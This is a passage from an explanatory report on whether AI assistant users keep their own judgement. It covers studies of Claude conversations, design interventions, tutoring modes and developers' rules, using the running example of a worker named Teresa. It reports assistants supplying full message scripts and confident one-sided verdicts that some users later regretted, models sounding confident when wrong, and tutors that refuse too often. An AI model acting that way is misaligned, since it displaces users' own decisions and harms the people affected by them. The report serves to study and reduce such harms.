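| Beliefs ("reality distortion") | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
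| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For actions, moderate cases were about 50 times as common as severe ones. Since Friday's exchange would count as mild or moderate, the first two columns are a better guide than the third to how often people hand over a single decision.

The rate varied widely with the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's summary puts it nearer 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

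To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the 96% figure is less impressive than it looks.

A test of this size also can't establish that the rarest results are accurate. A rate of 1 in 6,000 means about 250 conversations in the whole sample were rated severe for actions. If the model wrongly rated one in 1,000 of the 110,000 remaining conversations as severe, it would produce about 110 false cases, nearly half of that total. In a separate check, the first step made the opposite error, removing about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential.

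### From a low rate to a large number

Sharma and colleagues point out that low rates can still mean many conversations. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, and a rate of 1 in 113 means about 885,000 with moderate potential to distort actions.

These are numbers of conversations, not people, so one person who consults an assistant all day could account for several. The calculation also assumes that the rates for Claude apply to other assistants. An assistant that people use less for software and more for their private lives could have much higher rates.

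### Scripted messages and later regret

In the most common pattern for actions, Claude supplied complete scripts. Some users asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic interest. Claude told them exactly which words and emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending. They seemed to send its messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one.

For value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave confident verdicts on people after hearing only one side. Users rarely disputed these verdicts, but argued somewhat more often about what to do. Claude gave users the verdicts and scripts they asked for, and Anthropic stresses in its summary that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction.

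Sharma and colleagues speak of *actualised* disempowerment when a conversation contains signs that the user adopted a false belief or acted against her values. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. One group of about 50 cases involved people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". (The quotations in these descriptions are illustrative, not the users' exact words.)

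Regret is an imperfect sign that an action didn't fit someone's values. Many of these messages led to arguments, rejection or blocking, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves when those go badly. "It wasn't me" is better evidence than "I regretted it instantly" because it is about the message rather than its result. Conversely, someone who sent an assistant's words and got a good response may never have reason to wonder whether they fit her values.

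The researchers detected no actualised distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations. However, they had found no real examples to test that part of the classifier on, so it might have missed some cases. Detection also depended on the user recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted an assistant's view of what she owes her colleagues is unlikely to do either.

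### Change over time and approval ratings

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also increased within those subjects. Two new Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase took several months. The people who give ratings may also have changed. For example, as assistants make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may click to complain, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

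Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted inauthentic ones. It stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. High approval therefore doesn't show that users kept their own judgement.

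Companies train assistants using *preference models*, programs that predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much.

### What a transcript leaves out

All the ratings come from single conversations, so a user who asks for one verdict a day for a year would look like 365 people who each made one mild request. The transcript also ends when the user stops typing, so it would be the same whether Teresa sent the message at once or checked the rota and changed her mind.

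Users often don't react even when the assistant has plainly gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model examine 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Many of these users sent only one message and so had no chance to react, but even in longer conversations with a failure, 50% of users gave no sign. People are probably even less likely to object when the assistant's judgement is reasonable but not their own.

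*Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom worked for Anthropic, and it used Anthropic's models to rate conversations with Anthropic's assistant. The company has an interest in low rates, although these findings are hardly flattering. The researchers have published their rating instructions, so others can apply them to other assistants, but outsiders can't check the original ratings against the conversations.

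*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The Stanford University researchers used Clio and data from Anthropic to study 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In 72% of them, the person led and the AI assisted, while in 18% the AI did the task with little or no human input. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least important tasks, but in only 13% of those about tasks with the highest stakes. Both of these last figures may be too high, because people can edit a text after leaving the conversation.

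These figures are compatible with the other study, because leading a conversation is different from making the judgement. A user who keeps asking what to say next may direct the whole conversation without deciding anything in it. And the AI was most likely to take over in making presentation slides (59% of conversations), where people may hand over a lot of work but little judgement about what matters. In the highest-stakes tasks, people reworked the output less often than in tasks one level below (52% against 60%) and asked for explanations more often (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most, though asking for an explanation may also help people start to judge for themselves.

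### Testing the signs against behaviour

A sign is more useful if researchers have compared it with something outside the conversation. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, asked 111 people to finish a game of Othello, a board game, with an AI that would give the best move on request, and then to play two similar positions alone. People who more often explained their own thinking to the AI did better alone (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match), while those who more often asked for the solution did worse (−0.22). During the assisted game, people who asked for the solution more often had done better.

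The correlations don't show that thinking aloud caused the better play. The researchers found no link between thinking aloud and their measures of earlier skill, but people who explain their moves may be more interested in the game. The study also measured how well people played alone, so it doesn't show whether a moral or personal judgement was their own. Still, a person who asks "I'm inclined to speak to him first, because staff often swap shifts. What am I missing?" gives an assessor some evidence of their own thinking, which a person who only asks "Should I report him?" does not.

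Other useful signs don't appear in the text of a conversation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people using an AI whose answers contained planted errors. People who let more errors through tended to skip reading the task and to copy whole passages, while those who caught more read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some people hesitated over an error, asked the AI about it and then accepted it anyway, so asking the AI "are you sure?" is weak evidence that someone is judging for herself.

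Assessors should also record what the user asked for separately from what she received. The classifier in *Designing Against Deskilling* does this for each turn, so it counts a user as asking for the full answer even if she gets only a hint. If Teresa asks for a verdict and the assistant replies with questions, her request still shows what she was willing to hand over.

### Asking people about their own thinking

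Questionnaires can cover what happens after the conversation. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work, and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports that people with more confidence in AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills applied more. But the survey measured how much critical thinking people believed they had done. Some may also have had good reason to think less, because the AI was reliable for the task or a mistake would have done little harm.

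*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) looked at critical thinking in general. Gerlich analysed surveys and interviews with 666 people by comparing groups and calculating correlations, according to SBS Swiss Business School's *2024 Study on AI Tools in Society* (2025). Dolan (2025) reports in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* that more frequent users of AI tools had weaker critical thinking. Gerlich links this to cognitive offloading, and the pattern was strongest among younger people. The correlations can't establish that AI use weakened anyone's thinking. People who dislike effortful thought may use AI more, which would fit Shaw and Nave's finding that such people were more likely to follow AI's errors.

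*Human-Centered AI Metacognition* presents a Chinese-language scale for how well people preserve their *cognitive autonomy*, the capacity to judge independently even when help is available. The scale covers whether people know what AI is good at, check what it produces and control how much it takes part in their thinking. In three studies, the answers fitted a single underlying trait. People who scored higher also reported more autonomous offloading, which means using AI to extend their own thinking.

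That supports the scale only to a limited extent, because both measures are self-reports. Someone who wrongly believes that she checks everything will score well on both. The items also cover general habits, so a high score wouldn't show whether Teresa judged for herself on a particular Friday.

Self-reports are least reliable when people don't notice that their judgement has shifted. Teresa could report that she accepted an answer without scrutiny only if she remembered that she hadn't scrutinised it. She would instead remember reading the assistant's reasons and agreeing with them, which feels much like having thought the matter through. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants denied that ChatGPT's advice had changed their judgement, although it had influenced some of them. Self-ratings were also misleading in Li and colleagues' Othello study. After playing alone, people who had used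 the AI earlier rated their success higher than people who had never had it, but they had not played reliably better.

People may not know whether they deferred to an assistant, but they can report more accurately on what they did. Teresa knows, for example, whether she opened the rota before pressing send. Good questions are about recent, specific acts, such as whether she changed the draft and whom else she asked.

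### Signs an assessor can use

| Sign | How far to trust it |
|---|---|
| She gives her own view or reasons before asking | Fair evidence that she is thinking, though researchers have tested it only in games |
| She asks for verdicts repeatedly and accepts them | A good reason to look closer, but she may have weighed them after the conversation |
| She argues back | Good evidence if she disputes a particular claim, weak if she only asks "are you sure?" |
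| The message she sent matches the draft | Strong evidence about who chose the words, weaker about who made the decision |
| She says later that the words or choice weren't hers | Strong evidence when it happens, but its absence means little |
| She can name something she checked before acting | Good evidence if someone can confirm it |
| She says that she generally thinks critically about AI output | Weak evidence about any particular judgement |
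| She approved of the conversation | Almost no evidence that the judgement was her own |

The signs work best together. An assessor could use the transcript to find Friday's exchange and compare the assistant's draft with the message Teresa sent. Within a few days, the assessor could ask her what she did between getting the draft and sending the message, and what would make her withdraw the report. Transcripts alone are better for comparing large groups, such as users of two versions of an assistant, because many individual errors then matter less, as long as they affect both groups equally.

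An employer who wants to use these signs should get employees' consent, since people tell assistants about their health, their marriages and their colleagues. The signs may become less reliable once people know about them. If Teresa knew her manager was counting how often she gave a reason before asking a question, she could easily add a reason without having thought about the question.

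## Design changes tested for keeping users thinking

Designers have tried several ways to get people to think while they use an AI assistant. These address two problems, over-reliance and the loss of a skill, or failure to gain it, because the assistant does the work. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A warning next to a doubtful mortgage total could stop Teresa from relying on a wrong figure, but it wouldn't teach her to compare offers. Working out every total herself would give her practice, but she might still believe the assistant's next mistake about her colleague.

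### Showing people how much they hand over

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested whether people hand over less work to an AI if they can see how much they are handing over. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a test of six similar problems without AI. After each practice problem, they saw the correct solution. Most could also ask an AI for help during practice. The AI gave hints unless they asked for the complete answer.

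The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of about 140. One group had no AI, and another had only the AI. A third had the AI and, after each problem, a short note that a language model wrote based on their conversation with the assistant. The note described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. For example, it might point out that they had practised reading the working rather than doing it. A bar showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes never told people to use the AI less.

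The fourth group earned points that depended on how much help they requested. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for nothing or only for hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. The fifth group had both the notes and the points.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Practice problems solved | Test problems solved without AI |
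|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and notes | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, notes and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

People who got notes asked for the answer less often than the other people who had AI, by 5.1 percentage points, and solved 5.3 points more of the test. The test improvement is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from just below zero to 10.7 points, and it counts as statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for one. People with notes did only about as well as people who had never had the AI, so the notes may have prevented a loss from using it.

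The notes seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. After asking for one answer, people without notes asked for the next one 69.7% of the time, compared with 55.9% for people with notes. But the notes didn't stop people from asking for a first answer, and they didn't make people better at predicting their own test scores.

People who got the notes solved as many practice problems as the others and didn't rate the work as harder. The main drawback was reading time, which the researchers limited by keeping each of the three parts to one or two sentences. They also instructed the model to vary its wording, because people stop reading notes that are all alike. If this change failed in everyday use, it would probably be because people stopped reading the notes. Participants had to confirm that they had reviewed each note, but anyone can click the button without reading. It is also unclear whether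 the benefit lasts, because the test came straight after practice.

The points did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. They led people to use the AI less overall, and people who had only the points rated the work as harder than people who had only the notes. One participant asked for help in the right direction to "easily earn 5 points". In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, money combined with immediate feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers. The money rewarded people for judging the AI's answers well, whereas the points rewarded them for asking for less.

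This experiment tested only skill. The assistant's answers were reliable, so the results can't show whether notes would help people notice bad advice. A note could have told Teresa on Friday that the verdict, the reasons and the wording had all come from the assistant. That seems promising, but working with fractions is very different from making a decision about a colleague.

### Answering before the assistant does

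Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace it to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. In AI tools, designers have delayed the recommendation or asked people to make their own decision before seeing it, according to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

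In the best-known test, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with an interface that simply explained the AI's recommendations, according to Ghosh and colleagues. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Later results have been less consistent. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias in some research, and that doctors can develop "alert fatigue", where they see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

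Answering first can also make people less accurate. In the earlier example of 100 mortgage questions, Teresa scored 77 by keeping 3 of the 10 answers that only she had right and accepting 24 of the 30 that only the assistant had right. If writing down her own answers had made her more attached to them, she might have kept 6 of the 10 but accepted only 18 of the 30. She would have followed fewer of the assistant's wrong answers, but her score would have fallen to 74.

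Answering before seeing the assistant's answer is mainly a remedy for over-reliance. It could also preserve skill if people make a real attempt at the problem. Someone who resents the extra step can type the first thing that comes to mind and then copy the assistant's answer.

### Hints and questions in place of solutions

An AI tutor that withholds the solution is meant to build the student's skill. The tutor in Bastani and colleagues' school experiment prevented a loss of learning but produced no gain, and later studies of AI tutors have also had mixed results.

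Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly gave 132 programming students one of four AI teaching assistants, which differed in their style of guidance and in how much they knew about the problem and the student's attempt. Students gave the lowest ratings to an assistant that taught through Socratic questions and had full information about their work, and felt it gave them less support in completing the task. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that such guardrails "are not automatically better for learning". Low ratings alone wouldn't prove this, since students may dislike a method that teaches them well, but students who find an assistant unhelpful have a reason to stop using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

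*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) followed students on a course in mathematical proof, some of whom got access to a tutoring chatbot earlier than others. Early access raised homework scores but made no significant difference to midterm exam scores, so the chatbot would have looked successful if judged by homework alone. The difference in homework scores disappeared once the other students had the chatbot too.

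*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) bases its finding on learning results from 4,768 students in 44 classes. The researchers excluded ten other classes from these results because students could have used AI in the assessments. Each instructor wrote a plan for using AI in their own course and explained how it might affect learning. Because these plans differed, the trial supports letting teachers design the AI's role more than it supports any particular feature, such as hints.

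The effects of a tutor's style may also appear only later. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared a Socratic tutor with one that helped students improve their prompts. In a small group of graduate students, the differences between the two emerged over time, not during the guided sessions.

Some students can learn more with ordinary AI tools, without a special tutor. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed AI tools, including ChatGPT. Students in those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays later without AI.

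Most of those who used AI had it explain things, and their gains lasted, while gains faded for the 9% who had it do the work. This comparison is weak because the 9% is probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to use AI this way. The main result is stronger because it comes from random assignment. It suggests that an unrestricted assistant can help people learn when they have a fixed amount of time and use it mostly for explanations.

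### When students switch the hints off

Kapoor, Denny and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, describe a programming assistant that gave guided help and withheld answers unless students turned the guidance off with a "See Solution" button. Of 885 students with three problems to complete, 50% used the button at least once and 14% used it on all three.

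This is very different from what students say they want, though they can sincerely hold a preference and still act against it. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of 330 students, only 3.0% wanted an AI tutor to give them the answer directly. But only 17.5% wanted more time to think, and 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand. Most wanted help when they were stuck halfway through a problem.

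Removing the button might not help. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor in which a separate component decides how much help to allow without reading the student's messages, so students can't get more help by arguing for it. But according to the paper, students will return to unrestricted chatbots if the tutor refuses too often. The tutor's designers therefore count excessive blocking as a failure, and would rather rewrite a reply that gives away too much than refuse.

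*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a Socratic chatbot used in a course of about fifteen students. The teacher found it excellent for students who were willing to engage but useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". An instructor interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) made the same point about optional study modes. These are teachers' impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the figures for the "See Solution" button. An AI tutor that works well in a supervised experiment may therefore do little for the same students at home.

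### Learning modes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI (study mode), Anthropic (Learning Mode) and Google (Guided Learning) have added tutoring features to their general assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) explains that its version uses guiding questions, hints and quizzes in place of quick answers. Study mode runs on the same model with added written instructions, which the company admitted could cause inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. Users can turn it on or off at any point in a conversation.

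*TeachLM* (2025) describes an informal test of all three, based on dozens of conversations. It calls their teaching abilities "rudimentary" and reports that they often missed what the student needed, relied on multiple-choice questions and gave away answers. The team that ran the test was developing its own teaching model, and the companies have since replaced the models tested.

OpenAI and Google have run randomised trials of their own features.

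| | OpenAI's study mode | Google's Guided Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | More than 300 at college | 1,763 at junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone |
| Use | Sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam | About half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks |
| Comparison | Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, without AI summaries | Ordinary lessons |
| Result | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience | 0.258 standard deviations higher |

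The study mode results come from OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), which calls them early and reports that technical problems reduced studying time in neuroscience. OpenAI concluded that exam scores miss much of how students learn with AI, and is developing a wider set of measures. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the microeconomics result, which comes from ordinary exam scores.

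Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain in the Sierra Leone trial that would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. An outside organisation ran the tests, and teachers in both groups had the same training. Students asked for direct answers in only 5.0% of conversations, but they worked in pairs on shared devices during a lesson their teacher had planned. They had much less opportunity to open another chatbot than a student alone at home. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the feature could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

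Neither trial compared the learning mode with the same company's ordinary assistant, so they show that students can learn with these features, but not that the questions and hints caused the learning. This matters because Contractor and Reyes's students also learned more with ordinary AI tools. The trials also measured learning rather than resistance to wrong advice. A student might do better in microeconomics after using study mode and still accept wrong advice from it.

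### Showing uncertainty, sources and alternatives

If an assistant tells Teresa "I'm not sure whether this fee applies", she is more likely to check the fee. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on how assistants present their answers. People relied on answers less when the assistant expressed uncertainty in the first person, but explanations could make them rely on answers more. Links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, but both sources and explanations could make them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

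When an assistant expresses uncertainty, people may reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Expressing uncertainty improves judgement only if the assistant does it more often when it is wrong. That is hard to achieve, given the research Margondai and colleagues cite showing that models express high confidence even when they are wrong. Users will also learn to ignore an assistant that attaches the same warning to everything.

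People often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations prevent blind acceptance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A mortgage total with its fees listed meets this condition because Teresa can see that one is missing, whereas three paragraphs on why an honest employee reports irregularities give her nothing to compare with the rota.

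An assistant can also explain why it preferred one option to a plausible alternative. Ghosh and colleagues report that such explanations have reduced over-reliance, as have explanations that deliberately leave part of the reasoning to the user. In some cases these explanations also supported longer-term learning without making people less accurate on the task. They are among the few changes with some evidence on both problems. On Friday the assistant could have set out the case for reporting the man beside the case for speaking to him first, though Teresa could still have skipped to the recommendation at the end.

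Telling people that the AI may have values of its own reduced their reliance on it in the writing tasks studied in *Framing an AI with Values*. But using less of an AI's text doesn't necessarily bring people's writing closer to their own views.

### Prompts to question the answer

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that interrupt people after the AI has replied. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. Before giving their final assessment, people in one group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

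People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Using both prompts was no better than looking for assumptions alone. None of the prompts significantly increased the mental effort people reported. People considered the what-if question more helpful than looking for assumptions, although it had worse results.

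A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main finding. It found that people who looked for assumptions were much less likely than the control group to assess the plans correctly. But it also found that people did better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. This could be because the analysis counted correct assessments as incorrect and vice versa, in which case it would favour the assumptions prompt. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that any of the prompts is better than a "Proceed" button.

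The prompts were easy to get through without thinking. People could choose an assumption from a list, no choice counted as wrong, and one response was enough to continue. Stricter prompts would be harder to click through but also more annoying, the same trade-off Buçinca and colleagues found. The tested prompts also focus on catching errors. Finding the flaw in someone else's plan is a useful skill, but it gives people little practice in making one.

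### A proposal for deliberate friction

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that assistants are too easy to agree with, and blame the habit of designing software to be as effortless as possible. They propose "scaffolded cognitive friction". Several AI agents would work on a question, at least one of them as a devil's advocate, and the user would see where they disagree instead of a single agreed answer. The user would then have to choose between the agents' positions and justify the choice.

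The proposal separates how much work a person delegates from how much thinking the interface demands. Teresa could delegate all the research on her colleague's claims to the agents and still have to make up her own mind, because they would give her two conflicting conclusions.

Xu and colleagues have not tested such design changes on users. Their data come from a program that classified 1,223 research papers by their position on friction, and 67.3% of those from early 2026 favoured effortless design. The share that defended users' independent thinking fell from 19.1% in 2025 to 13.1% in 2026, but the second figure covers only about ten weeks. These figures don't measure how users think. Xu and colleagues also cite some encouraging research on AI critics and propose measuring mental effort through eye movements, pupil size and brain activity. They acknowledge that restless eye movements could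 mean either careful analysis or confusion.

A test would also need to check whether people can judge the disagreement. The experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues suggest this may be hard for people who are unsure of the answer themselves. If Teresa knows nothing about shift swaps and both agents are fluent, she may pick the one that sounds better. She might also find the argument tiring and ask a different assistant for a straight answer.

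## When an assistant should answer, ask or hold back

Designers can build an assistant that makes people think before it helps them, but someone has to decide when it should do so. A student practising fractions may need a hint, while a payroll officer with a noon deadline needs the total. The companies that make assistants have written rules about this, and a European law covers part of it.

### The developers' rules

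Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training, but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. Under the January 2026 text, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide the code. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. Under the constitution, Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

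OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively unless asked to take a particular perspective. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

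In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said that the assistant must never steer a user in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by concealing relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints and omitting others, or refusing to discuss a controversial topic. The assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions and generally give context without taking a stance on moral ones, except where fundamental human rights are at issue, as with slavery.

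One example in that version is close to Teresa's case. A user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant leaves the decision to the user and asks what was happening when the feelings began to change. In the rejected reply, the assistant answers yes and says that merely asking shows the relationship is over.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). His main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The break-up example has a similar weakness. The rejected reply is so glib that almost anyone would reject it, and the example leaves open what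 the assistant should do if it has a careful, well-supported opinion that the user wants to hear.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions for people to make.

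High-risk systems include many intended for recruiting and evaluating workers, assessing students or deciding who gets credit, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation should check the current dates.

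A general assistant doesn't become a high-risk system just because someone asks it about a colleague. If Teresa's hospital were in the EU and bought a product intended to monitor how its staff behave, that product would probably count as high-risk. The same verdict on the same man could therefore carry a legal duty of oversight if it came from that product but not if it came from a general assistant. The duty is also fairly weak protection against automation bias, because someone can know all about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. Green's review of oversight policies gives little reason to think a warning would be enough.

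### Who decides what the user would endorse

The constitution's test has an advantage over simpler ones because it lets people hand over work they don't care to do, without treating all dependence as harmful, and doesn't take their satisfaction at the time as proof that all is well. But on Friday afternoon Teresa hasn't yet reflected on the exchange. During the conversation, only the assistant can predict what she would think, using whatever its developer has trained into it.

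People are not very good at this kind of prediction. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants could restrict or impose other people's choices. When they knew what the other person preferred, they gave it about as much weight as their own preference in deciding what to impose. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a developer who writes training examples for an assistant is in a similar position. One who thinks that people ought to make up their own minds will easily believe that Teresa would agree on reflection, and one who hates wasting time will believe that she'd have wanted the draft.

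There may also be no settled preference to predict. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein judge people's choices by their "purified" preferences, roughly what they would choose if they deliberated without error. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* objects that people have no stable ranking of their options and construct their preferences when they face a choice. If so, Teresa's reflection could depend on what prompts it. She might endorse the report if reminded of what false claims cost the hospital, but regret it if reminded of her six years working with the man. An assistant that leads her reflection can then produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify its behaviour.

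OpenAI's new Spec sensibly warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The model can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email and help her think about it. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

This makes the prediction a reason to raise a point, but not enough to settle anything. On Friday the assistant could have told Teresa that she might later wish she had spoken to her colleague first. If she had considered that and still wanted the message, the prediction alone would not have been a good reason to refuse to write it.

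The best evidence is what the user has said she wants, such as "I need to be able to do this myself" or "just give me the figure". Priorities she mentioned before asking are also useful. A run of similar requests is weaker evidence, since someone who asks for five verdicts in a week may have formed a habit or may just be having a difficult week. Thanks and a friendly tone are very weak evidence.

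Past conversations can add to this, and the new Spec has guidance on using them. But a stored preference may be out of date or may have come from the assistant itself. It would often be simpler to ask Teresa, when nothing is at stake, whether she wants opinions on people at work or help forming her own, and to let her change her answer later.

### A table of defaults

An assistant often knows too little about the user to predict much, so it needs defaults. The features of a request that matter most are the kind of judgement and the user's aim.

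Someone can check the answer to a technical question, but the answer to a personal one depends on priorities the assistant may not know. The answer to a moral question usually affects someone outside the conversation and is hard to check.

The user's aim changes what counts as help. If she wants to learn, a complete answer can defeat her purpose even when it is right. If she only wants something done, a question about her reasoning interrupts her. If she wants to make a decision, she needs to understand what it depends on, because she will have to live with the result and perhaps explain it to others.

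| | She wants to get it done | She wants to learn | She wants to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Answer, and show the figures she would need to check it | Start with a hint, and give the full answer if she still wants it | Recommend an option and name the fact that would change the recommendation |
| **Personal** | Carry out her choice, and ask only if a priority is missing | Ask questions that help her find out what she wants | Ask what matters to her, then work out which option fits |
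| **Moral** | Help with what she has decided, and mention any serious gap in the facts | Set out opposing reasons and ask her to answer them | Give the considerations, ask for missing facts and her own view, and offer an opinion if she asks for one |

These are only starting points. In an emergency, the assistant should answer at once, whatever the kind of question. If a missing fact could reverse the answer, the assistant should ask for it even when the user is in a hurry. A user who repeats her request after the assistant asks a question has usually made it clear what she wants.

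Many requests belong in more than one row. "Which mortgage should I sign?" combines a technical question about cost with a personal one about the freedom to move. The assistant can give Teresa the two totals immediately and ask about her plans before it recommends anything. The same approach helps when her aim is unclear. If the assistant supplies the part she can check and asks one question about the rest, a wrong guess about her aim wastes perhaps half a minute of her time, whereas a wrong guess in the other direction could lead to her colleague losing his job.

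### Three replies about the colleague

In the table, Teresa's question on Friday is a moral one from someone who wants to make the decision herself. It also includes the technical question of whether the claims are false.

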